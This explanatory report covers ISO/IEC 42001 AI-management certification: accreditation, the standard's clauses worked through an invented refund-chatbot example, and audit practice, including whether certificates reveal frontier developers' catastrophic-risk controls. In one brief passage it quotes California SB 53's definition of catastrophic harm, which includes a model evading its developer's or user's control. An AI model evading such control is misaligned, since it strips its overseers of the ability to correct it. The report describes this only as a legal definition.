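# ISO/IEC 42001 certification in enterprise AI procurement, and what it shows about catastrophic-risk controls

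## What is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation governs its artificial intelligence (AI). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a document in which a private auditing firm attests that an organisation's arrangements meet that standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. According to ISO (2023), it applies to organisations of any size or sector that provide or use AI-based products or services. A hospital that buys an AI triage tool can seek certification, and so can the company that trained the tool's model.

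The certificate usually comes up in procurement, when a company that wants to buy an AI service sends the supplier a questionnaire about security, privacy and, increasingly, AI governance. American universities share one such questionnaire, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, and its current version includes new questions on AI. The buyer may ask whether the supplier holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and a certified supplier answers yes and attaches the certificate as a PDF. How much the buyer can rely on the certificate depends on who issued it and what the issuer examined.

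### Who stands behind the certificate

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42, but they don't certify companies against them. ISO forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification and says that a company "cannot be certified by ISO". Someone who suspects a false claim has to complain first to the firm that issued the certificate. If that fails, ISO will help the parties talk, but it doesn't guarantee a resolution.

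The supplier hires and pays a certification body, a firm such as BSI, Bureau Veritas or DNV, whose auditors compare the supplier's arrangements with the standard. If they are satisfied, the firm issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

ISO and IEC also write rules for certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits a certification body from selling its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits (ISO, 2025). It was published in July 2025, so certification bodies issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any published AI-specific rules for the first year and a half after that standard came out.

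Certification bodies depend on fees from the companies they certify, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so accreditation bodies examine and approve them. ANAB does this in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2021) says that national governments usually appoint or recognise accreditation bodies, and that their assessments go further than an ordinary audit by also judging whether the certifier's staff know the subject, its methods are valid and its decisions are impartial. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Since January 2026 they have done so through a single worldwide organisation, Global ACI. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports that its members come from 142 countries. Global ACI's recognition arrangement lets a buyer in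 Ohio rely on a certificate from a certification body that RvA approved.

Accreditation of certification bodies is still new for AI. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI management systems* later reported that 15 certification bodies had applied to it. UKAS took longer. It ran a pilot first, then granted its first accreditation to BSI, which announced it on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025), almost two years after the standard came out. ANAB approved BSI in March 2026, making it the first certification body to hold all three accreditations, according to BSI (2026).

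### What the auditors certify

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system (AIMS), not the organisation itself or its products and services. ISO uses the term "management system" for the connected elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs the processes to achieve them. These include who is responsible for what, which steps they follow and what records they keep. An AIMS is a management system for the AI that an organisation develops, provides or uses.

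ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, makes the boundary easier to see. Suppose a factory that makes kettles holds an ISO 9001 certificate. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement from ISO and IAF, the accreditation bodies' former world association, lists what the factory's customers may expect. The factory has specified what its kettles must do and monitors them against that specification. When a fault turns up, even after delivery, it corrects the fault and looks for the cause. A customer can reasonably have some confidence that the kettles will mostly be as described. But the kettles themselves are not certified, and the customer cannot conclude that every kettle is sound or that the kettles are better than a competitor's.

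A laboratory has to test a kettle to find out whether it gives electric shocks. In product certification, a certification body then compares the results with a safety standard for kettles and lets the factory put a mark on the box.

The same separation holds for AI. An auditor of an AI management system checks how a company decides which risks to assess, who signs off the result and whether staff follow the procedure. A product certifier, working under a different set of rules (ISO/IEC 17065), would compare a particular AI product with requirements written for that product. A model tester gives the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and measures how far it gets. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a model test of whether a model could materially help cause catastrophic harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may read the records of such a test, but the standard sets up a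 way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023).

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified model" therefore contradicts the notice on its own certificate. The body running a product certification scheme can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks, but it still has to examine the product.

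European regulators found the same limit when they looked for standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is concerned with what AI products could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission requested a separate standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

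The certificate also states a scope and refers to a particular version of the statement of applicability, and these determine how much it covers. The scope is the set of activities, products and roles included in the audit. The certified organisation sets the scope itself and can make it narrow. Under ISO's definitions, if the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part within the scope, and "top management" refers to whoever runs that part. A company could include one cloud service, leave out its research laboratory, and still hold a valid certificate. The statement of applicability lists the controls the organisation has adopted and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. The certificate need only identify the version of the statement, so a buyer who wants to know which controls the auditors considered has to ask the supplier for the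 statement itself.

### Accredited, unaccredited and "aligned"

Suppliers use similar phrases for different things. An accredited certificate comes from a certification body that an accreditation body has approved to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation may cover only some of a certification body's work, so one accredited for information security audits is not necessarily accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers can check the list of approvals that the accreditation body publishes.

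An unaccredited certificate comes from a firm that no accreditation body has checked for this work. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a firm without it may still be reputable, but the buyer has no outside evidence that the auditors were competent and independent of the client. In *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI has a commercial interest in this concern because it sells accredited audits, but the dates above do suggest that many early buyers of certification had few accredited firms to choose from.

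Checking whether a certificate is accredited takes a few minutes. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs readers to CertSearch, an online database that includes only accredited certificates, or to the certification and accreditation bodies. If a supplier's certificate doesn't appear in CertSearch, it makes sense to ask the issuing firm which body accredited it and for what.

Some suppliers call themselves "aligned with" or "compliant with" ISO/IEC 42001. These terms have no fixed meaning, and according to Advisera's *Accredited ISO certification versus non-accredited*, a company can claim compliance without any independent assurance. The claim may rest on a full internal audit, which ISO accepts as a basis for a company's own declaration of conformity, or on a brief checklist review. A buyer who wants more assurance can audit the supplier directly. ISO also recognises this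 approach and does not rank accredited certification above it.

### The documents buyers request alongside it

Buyers who ask for ISO/IEC 42001 usually ask for other certifications too, most often ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, which means keeping data and systems confidential, intact and available. ISO's management-system standards share a structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions, so a company that already holds ISO/IEC 27001 has internal audits, management reviews and document control in place before it starts on AI. ISO sells the two texts together at a 10% discount. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that security and compliance teams may pursue the AI standard as an extension of the security one. The two standards cover different subjects, though, so a company with very good information security can still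 release a model that gives dangerous advice.

A SOC 2 report is an American counterpart to ISO/IEC 27001, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the accountants' professional institute, the AICPA. The criteria always include security, and the supplier may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 2 report, which buyers tend to prefer, the accountants test whether the controls worked over a period of months and describe each test and any failures. The reader therefore learns more than from an ISO certificate, which shows only that the supplier passed its audit. The SOC 2 criteria were not written for AI and have little to do with how a model behaves.

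The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is free, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and a 2024 companion on generative AI adds twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. There is no official certificate for the framework, so a supplier can only state that it follows it, and the buyer has to find out how closely. A reviewer who needs a yes or no answer will therefore find it easier to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

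### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

Most companies that answer these questionnaires build on models that someone else trained. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models itself. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

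Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm from AI. The California law sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm counts only if a model causes it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools and chatbots that invent refund policies also do harm, and corporate buyers are far more likely to encounter them, but they fall outside this definition.

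A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with such a framework. They must describe, among other things, the capability thresholds they use, the mitigations they apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they use outside assessors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws that address safety frameworks.

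California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The law doesn't name a particular standard, but a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001.

The frontier developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold the certificate for some or all of their AI work. An article from the think tank CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark" but concedes that certification does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude cannot be misused. Corporate buyers receive the same kind of document from a frontier developer as from a firm that sells a scheduling assistant. When a frontier developer attaches its certificate to a questionnaire, does the buyer learn anything about the developer's controls against catastrophic risk, or does the certificate mainly satisfy an item on a compliance checklist?

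## What does the standard require a company to do?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set up a process for managing its AI, run it, check whether it works and correct what goes wrong. The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, fill about twelve pages. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, and Annex B is a much longer guide to carrying them out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the whole text as an Indian national standard. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) without modification in March 2026, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the 2023 and 2026 versions do not differ technically.

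ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The controls in Annex A use "shall", and Annex B repeats them with "should" and adds advice. A company has to consider the advice in Annex B, but it can do something else without justifying that choice in its statement of applicability. Departing from the advice is not in itself a nonconformity, because a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement.

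Suppose an online furniture shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The chatbot runs on a language model that the shop rents from a frontier developer, and it sometimes gives wrong advice about refunds. The shop and all its numbers below are invented to make the clauses easier to follow.

### Deciding what the management system covers

A company must first identify the internal and external issues that affect its AI management system (clause 4.1). The standard gives laws, contracts and competitors as examples, but doesn't require every company to consider them. The only specific issue every company must consider is climate change, and it may conclude that this isn't relevant.

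The shop also has to state what its AI systems are for and what its roles are. It is a customer of the model's developer, and it provides an AI service to its shoppers. These roles affect how far the requirements and controls apply. For instance, the shop has much less to do under the controls on data than a company that trains models.

The shop must next identify its interested parties (clause 4.2), meaning anyone who can affect its decisions, is affected by them or believes they are. These include its customers, the consumer-protection regulator and the staff who handle complaints. The shop must work out what each party requires and decide which of those requirements it will address through the AI management system. For example, it can record that customers want a human to answer every refund question and decide not to offer that.

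The shop then writes down the scope (clause 4.3), taking into account its circumstances and the interested parties' requirements. It includes the chatbot but leaves out the software it uses to screen job applicants, even though a bad hiring decision can hurt a person more than a bad answer about a sofa. The remaining clauses then apply only to the chatbot.

Top management must adopt an AI policy (clause 5.2) that suits the company's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. A one-page policy could meet these requirements. Management must also provide resources for the AI management system and make someone responsible for ensuring that it conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on its performance. The company sets its own AI objectives (clause 6.2), which must be measurable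 "if practicable". The shop's objective is to give wrong refund advice in fewer than 1% of refund conversations.

### Where the company draws the line on risk

Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to establish risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The clause contains no scale, unit or limit. The standard defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note makes the company responsible for choosing an understanding of risk that suits its context.

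Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) point out in *CORTEX*, a proposal for scoring AI risks, that the standard neither lists the ways AI systems fail nor gives a method for scoring them. They think standards of this kind omit these on purpose, so that companies can fit the details to their own business. In March 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing the standard.

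The shop chooses a 5-by-5 grid, a common tool in risk management. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, and multiplies the two numbers. It accepts any risk that scores 8 or lower.

| Rating | Likelihood: share of refund conversations with wrong advice | Severity: result for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Annoyance |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Hours of wasted time |
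| 3 | 1% to 3% | Lost money that the shop has to make good |
| 4 | 3% to 10% | Serious debt or lasting distress |
| 5 | Over 10% | Serious injury or death |

The definitions matter because clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that produces consistent, valid and comparable results when the company repeats it. If "likely" meant one thing in March and another in September, the shop couldn't tell whether the chatbot had improved. The process must identify the risks that help or hinder the company's AI objectives. For each risk, the company assesses the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood. It then compares the results with its risk criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

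Shop staff read 500 refund conversations. In 20 of them, or 4%, the chatbot told the customer the return period was 60 days when it was 30. That gives a likelihood of 4. Customers who relied on the advice sent their furniture back too late and lost money, which the shop had to repay, so the severity is 3. The score is 12, and the shop has to deal with the risk.

If the shop had set its limit at 12, the same chatbot would have been acceptable without changes, and the shop would still have met clause 6.1.2. A company's policy commits it to meeting applicable requirements, so it has to respect any limit set by law or contract. Otherwise, the company chooses its own limit. The way scores are calculated also affects which risks need treatment. On the shop's grid, for example, a fatal accident with the lowest likelihood rating scores 5 and needs no treatment.

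### Treating the risk

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which is what a company does about a risk once it has assessed it. The clause leaves the choice of treatment open. Companies usually avoid a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (an insurer, for example) or accept it. The shop decides to reduce the risk of wrong refund advice and picks four controls:

- The chatbot answers questions about refunds only by quoting the shop's current refund policy.
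- A member of staff takes over when the refund is worth more than £200.
- Before any change to the model or its instructions, staff test 500 refund conversations, and the new version goes live only if fewer than 1% contain wrong advice.
- Customers can report a wrong answer with one click.

The shop then has to compare its controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It finds that it has no plan for telling customers about incidents (control A.8.4), so it writes one. Annex B recommends human oversight in several places, but Annex A has no separate control for handing expensive refunds to a person, so the shop lists the handover as a control of its own.

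The shop records the result, with its reasons, in the statement of applicability. It excludes A.7.6, on preparing data, because the developer trained the model and the shop prepares no data itself. A company can also exclude a control if it found in its risk assessment that the control was unnecessary. But the company sets its own criteria for which risks need treatment, so accepting more risk can also shorten its list of controls.

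Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a customer page about the company's certification, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The introduction to Annex A supports this, saying that a company doesn't have to use every control listed and can design its own. The company still has to check its controls against all 38 in the annex and explain any it leaves out. Some controls also repeat requirements from the main clauses, so a company that excluded the AI policy control would still need an AI policy under clause 5.2.

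After the changes, the staff test another 500 conversations and find wrong advice in 3, or 0.6%. The likelihood falls to 2 and the severity stays at 3, so the new score is 6, which is under the limit. The standard requires the assessment to give valid results, but it doesn't specify a sample size. With 3 errors in 500 conversations, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, which would raise the likelihood to 3 and the score to 9, over the limit. A careful shop would test more conversations before recording a score, but a less careful one would record the 6.

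"Designated management" has to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. The company chooses who fills this role. At the shop, the head of customer service signs. At a frontier developer, it might be the chief executive or a product manager, since the clause specifies no rank. Nobody outside the company has to agree, including the customers who will receive the remaining wrong answers.

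### The controls in Annex A

Annex A sorts its 38 controls into nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10.

| Group | Number of controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, fitting it to other policies and reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Recording the data, tools, computers and people behind each system |
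| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals, groups and societies |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, documentation and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquiring and preparing data, and recording its quality and origin |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for users, reports of harm and notices of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Using AI responsibly and for its intended purpose |
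| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities with suppliers, partners and customers |

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the company to document an objective, a process, a plan or a result. A few controls go further. For example, data must meet quality requirements (A.7.4) and a system must meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment (A.6.2.5), though the company writes the requirements in both cases.

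Control A.6.2.4 requires the company to define and document how and when it will verify and validate an AI system. Verification usually means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Annex B recommends choosing test data that represent the real use, setting acceptable error rates, planning how to evaluate risks to people, and testing the system against these criteria. It doesn't specify a particular test or a pass mark.

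A company can still release a system that fails the company's own tests. Annex B recommends that the company reconsider or manage the shortcomings in the system's intended use and performance requirements, and work out how to address the effects on people. Suppose the shop had found wrong advice in 1.2% of conversations, just above its release limit. It could improve the chatbot, restrict it to questions about deliveries, or raise the limit to 1.5% and record its reasons. Raising the limit might look bad to an auditor, but the guidance on this control doesn't rule it out.

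The supplier control (A.10.3) matters to the shop because the shop didn't train the model. The shop needs a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products fits its own approach to responsible AI. Annex B recommends paying more attention to suppliers that pose more risk, obtaining adequate documentation from them and requiring them to correct a component that performs badly or harms people. A furniture shop has little power to make a frontier developer correct a model, but it can more easily collect the developer's documents, perhaps including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The control doesn't require suppliers to have one.

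The frontier developer is the supplier in this relationship. Under A.10.4, it has to consider its customers' expectations and needs. Annex B gives an example in which a supplier finds a risk in how customers use its product and treats the risk by telling them about it, so that they can treat it themselves. The developer might warn the shop that the model sometimes invents company policies. The developer would then record the risk as treated, but the shop would have to prevent the wrong refund advice.

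Control A.3.3 requires the company to have a process for its own staff to report concerns about its role in an AI system. Annex B advises that people should be able to report confidentially or anonymously, that qualified staff should have the power to investigate, and that the company should protect everyone involved from reprisals. A company could meet the control with a less protective process, but it would have to consider this advice first.

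### Assessing the effect on people and society

Risk assessment under the standard starts from the company's objectives. Clause 6.1.4 also requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the company determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The company must take account of the place and setting in which it deploys the system, record the result and consider it in its risk assessment. Because the requirement is in the main clauses, a company can't avoid it by excluding the A.5 controls.

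Annex B suggests that the company look for effects on individuals' legal position, opportunities in life, physical and psychological well-being and human rights, with special attention to children, older people, people with disabilities and workers. Effects on society include environmental damage, loss of access to jobs or credit, election misinformation and threats to national security. The company should also consider how people could misuse its systems to harm society.

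In its assessment, the shop finds that wrong refund advice hurts poorer customers most, because they can least afford to wait for their money. It also foresees that customers may misuse the chatbot by talking it into promising refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The shop adds this misuse to its list of risks and scores it on the same grid.

The standard doesn't contain a method for impact assessments, but a separate guide, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, came out in May 2025, about a year and a half after the standard. It includes an example template, a classification of harms and benefits, and an annex on using the guide with ISO/IEC 42001. The guide adds no requirements for certification.

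The guide's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives companies a lot of discretion. A company may decide to assess only its "high-risk" systems. If it does, it should document what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a short version of the assessment to decide which systems need the full one. The draft recommends considering a new assessment when the system's data, performance, users or intended use change, or when the law changes.

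The draft also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase very close to the one in clause 6.1.4, as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended* users. A customer who argues with the chatbot clearly fits this definition, but a criminal who breaks into a system may not, because the criminal is not an intended user. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define foreseeable misuse, so a company could read the term more broadly.

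The company must keep the results of its impact assessments, but it doesn't have to publish them and can decide which interested parties see them. The clause doesn't specify a result that would prevent deployment. A bad result goes into the risk assessment, where the company compares it with its own risk criteria.

### Keeping the system running

Clause 7 covers the support the management system needs. People whose work affects the company's AI performance must be competent, and the company must keep evidence of this, such as training records. At the shop, the staff who check the chatbot's refund advice must know the refund rules. Everyone working under the company's control must also know about the AI policy.

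Clause 8 requires the company to do what it has planned. It must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and do much the same for impact assessments. It must also carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that the treatment works. If the treatment doesn't work, the company must review it and update the plan. The company chooses the intervals and judges which changes are significant.

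Clause 9 requires the company to monitor its own results, but the company decides what to measure, how and when. It must also carry out internal audits to check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether it works in practice. The company may use its own employees or hire an outside firm, as long as the audits are objective and impartial. For example, an employee who wrote the chatbot's test procedure shouldn't audit it.

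Top management then reviews the system at planned intervals. According to the text the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the review must cover earlier decisions, changes in the company's circumstances, audit results, measurements, and trends in nonconformities. It must produce decisions about improvements and any changes the system needs. At the shop, the managers might look at six months of error rates and decide to test the chatbot monthly instead of quarterly.

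Clause 10 covers nonconformities. If the developer releases a new version of the model and the shop switches to it without first testing 500 conversations, the shop has broken its own procedure. That is a nonconformity even if the new version works perfectly. Wrong advice from the chatbot is not in itself a nonconformity, because the shop accepted a residual risk of 6 and so already expects some wrong answers.

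In this case it doesn't, and wrong refund advice rises to 2%. The shop has to correct the problem and deal with the consequences, so it turns off refund answers and contacts the customers who received bad advice. It must then look for the cause, and it finds that the developer had emailed notice of the change to an employee who had left. The standard also requires the shop to consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The software for product descriptions relies on the same mailbox, so the shop assigns the mailbox to two people. Later it has to check whether this solved the problem.

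### The records

Each step leaves something for an auditor to read. These are the main records in the shop's file:

| Record | Clause | What the shop's record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4.3 | The customer-service chatbot; applicant screening is outside |
| AI policy | 5.2 | The policy and the shop's commitments |
| Risk assessment process | 6.1.2 | The 5-by-5 grid, its definitions and the limit of 8 |
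| Risk assessment results | 8.2 | Wrong advice in 20 of 500 conversations, score 12 |
| Statement of applicability | 6.1.3 | The necessary controls, with the reason for excluding A.7.6 |
| Treatment plan | 6.1.3 | Four controls and an incident plan, with the signature accepting the residual risk |
| Treatment results | 8.3 | Wrong advice in 3 of 500 conversations, score 6 |
| Impact assessment results | 8.4 | Effects on poorer customers, and attempts to obtain undeserved refunds |
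| Internal audit and management review | 9.2, 9.3 | Findings, error rates and the decision to test monthly |
| Nonconformity and corrective action | 10.2 | The skipped test, its cause, the new mailbox arrangement and the later check |

An auditor can use this file to trace the refund risk from the original 12 to the 6 that the head of customer service accepted. The file also gives the shop's limit, 8, but the shop doesn't have to show that other retailers use a similar limit or that its customers would agree with it.

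The standard sets no length or format for these records, and a note says they will vary with the size and complexity of the company. The shop's records might fit in one folder and a frontier developer would need many more, but both would follow the same clauses and choose their own limits.

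## What does the auditor check?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company's arrangements for managing AI meet the standard and whether the company follows them. The auditor relies mostly on records, interviews and observation of staff at work. No rule requires the auditor to test an AI model.

NABCB, India's accreditation body, sets out the audit rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 in a checklist for certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). To see how the rules work, suppose the furniture shop now wants a certificate for its refund chatbot. The numbers in this example are still invented.

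### Applying and agreeing the scope

The shop picks a certification body and applies to it. The application states the scope the shop wants, its sites, the work it outsources and the name of any consultant who helped set up its AI management system. The certification body checks that it has people competent to do the audit. It can turn the shop down, but it has to explain why. If it accepts, the two sign a contract.

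The shop proposes the scope, but under ISO/IEC 42006 the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certification body must also check that the risk assessment covers connections to services outside the scope, so the shop has to consider the risks of running its chatbot on a rented model. As worded, though, these duties don't seem to stop the shop from leaving out its software for screening job applicants, which is a separate AI system.

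A certificate's scope can be very narrow. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certification body Alcumus ISOQAR, includes a sample scope statement that covers only the use of a single hosted platform by operations managers in a company's sales and marketing teams, to check and report sales and marketing data. A company with this certificate could have thousands of other employees using AI for other things.

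Before the audit, the certification body must also ask whether the company will withhold any confidential material. ISO's examples are source code, raw data and records of how well controls work. The audit can't go ahead until the company arranges access to the material, unless the auditors decide they can do an adequate audit without it. The certificate doesn't have to include a note that the company withheld something, so a buyer wouldn't find out from it.

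### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 contains the rules for audit time, which start from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. That number can be far smaller than the total workforce. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, published by the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of figures that the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. In the table, an "AI producer" is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment.

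| People involved in AI | Auditor days: AI producer | Auditor days: AI developer, provider or user | Auditor days: several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day. For a company with 3,000 staff, 150 of whom work on AI, the starting figure is 9 auditor days if the company only uses AI and 17.5 if it has several roles. Three auditors could complete 17.5 auditor days in about six working days. That time has to cover clauses 4 to 10, the company's controls, discussions within the audit team and writing the report.

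The certification body then adjusts the figure. The Irish certification body NSAI describes adjustments for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems. Sensiba also counts part-time work on AI by converting the hours into full-time equivalents.

Sensiba's figures for audit time stop at 175 people, but a frontier developer might have 3,000 in scope. Extrapolating their trend to 3,000 gives very roughly 30 to 45 auditor days for a company with several roles. This estimate isn't a calculation under Annex A, but it suggests the audit would take weeks rather than months. Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount, so auditors see a smaller share of the staff's work at a large developer.

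### Stage 1: the documents

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to understand how it designed its AI management system and whether it is ready for the full audit. These include the risk assessment, the AI policy and the information security policy. The certification body LRQA usually spends two days on its visit before planning stage 2, including time reviewing the business context with top management, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*.

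At the shop, the auditors read the scope, the 5-by-5 risk grid and the statement of applicability. They may ask why the shop excluded the control on preparing data, or whether two employees using the grid would give the same risk the same score. If the scores would differ, the shop doesn't meet clause 6.1.2. But the auditors don't know yet whether anyone at the shop follows the documents.

The auditors report what they found, including any weaknesses that could become nonconformities in stage 2. The shop gets time to deal with these before stage 2 begins. If the shop isn't ready, the certification body may postpone or cancel stage 2.

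### Stage 2: the practice

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company's practices match its documents. They agree on the dates with the company and share the audit plan in advance. A guide from the company normally accompanies each auditor but must not interfere.

One auditor at the shop picks a change that staff made to the chatbot in May and asks for the test record. It shows that staff tested 500 refund conversations two days before the change went live and found wrong advice in 4. The auditor asks the employee who ran the test how she decided which answers were wrong. Another auditor watches another employee take over a refund worth more than £200. These checks together give fairly good evidence that the shop follows its procedure.

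ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the auditors to determine whether the company has identified the controls it needs, given its risk assessment, and whether it has achieved its AI objectives. The auditors can use the shop's own error rates to judge whether it met its 1% target for wrong refund advice, so their conclusion depends on how well the shop measures those rates.

The auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the shop changed the chatbot 40 times in a year and skipped the test twice. An auditor who picks 5 of the 40 changes at random has only a 24% chance of finding a skipped test. With 10 changes the chance rises to 44%. A good auditor would improve these odds by choosing changes that came just before a rise in complaints. The auditors must still warn, both at the closing meeting and in the audit report, that they worked from a sample.

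Sampling works even less well against falsified records. If an employee invented a test report with 500 plausible conversations, an auditor who only read it would probably accept it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to verify information before they use it as evidence, but lets them choose the method. For example, they could compare the report with the chatbot's logs or ask the employee to repeat part of the test.

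### Does the auditor ever test the model?

An auditor may test an AI model, but neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to use three methods: interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documents and records. NABCB's copy of the list includes the words "but are not limited to", so an auditor could also type refund questions into a chatbot. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to understand AI and machine learning.

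Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, comes closest to expecting technical depth. Its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026) requires certification bodies to show that they know and apply the standards that accompany ISO/IEC 42001. It also lists related technical standards, including ones on the robustness of neural networks and the performance of classification models. An auditor who knows these standards could tell a serious robustness test from a poor one when reading a company's records, but the circular doesn't direct auditors to run such tests themselves.

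At a frontier developer, the auditors might read that staff ran a dangerous-capability evaluation in March, that the model stayed below the developer's threshold, and that the responsible manager approved its release. They could confirm that this followed the developer's procedure. They wouldn't have to repeat the evaluation or check whether a better one would have given a different result. A weak evaluation can leave the same signatures and dates as a strong one, so telling them apart depends heavily on the auditors' own expertise.

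The auditors check whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal requirements, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, this is not a legal compliance audit.

If the audit evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor must report it to the company and, if possible, to the certification body. The response can include changing or stopping the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains no instruction to warn a regulator or the company's customers, and its confidentiality rules generally prevent auditors from telling outsiders without the company's written consent, unless the law requires disclosure.

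### Nonconformities and the decision

Auditors have to tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They must not suggest its cause or a solution, because that would come close to consulting. The company has to find the cause itself and propose a correction by a deadline.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. One skipped test at the shop would probably be minor, but a failure by staff to test any change at all would almost certainly be major.

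The certification body can't issue a certificate until it has verified that the company corrected every major nonconformity. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to carry out stage 2 again. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it, so a company can be certified while minor nonconformities remain open.

People who took no part in the audit make the final certification decision, using the audit report and the auditors' recommendation. This gives some protection against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. The people deciding need only general knowledge of AI if someone else with the technical knowledge has reviewed the report.

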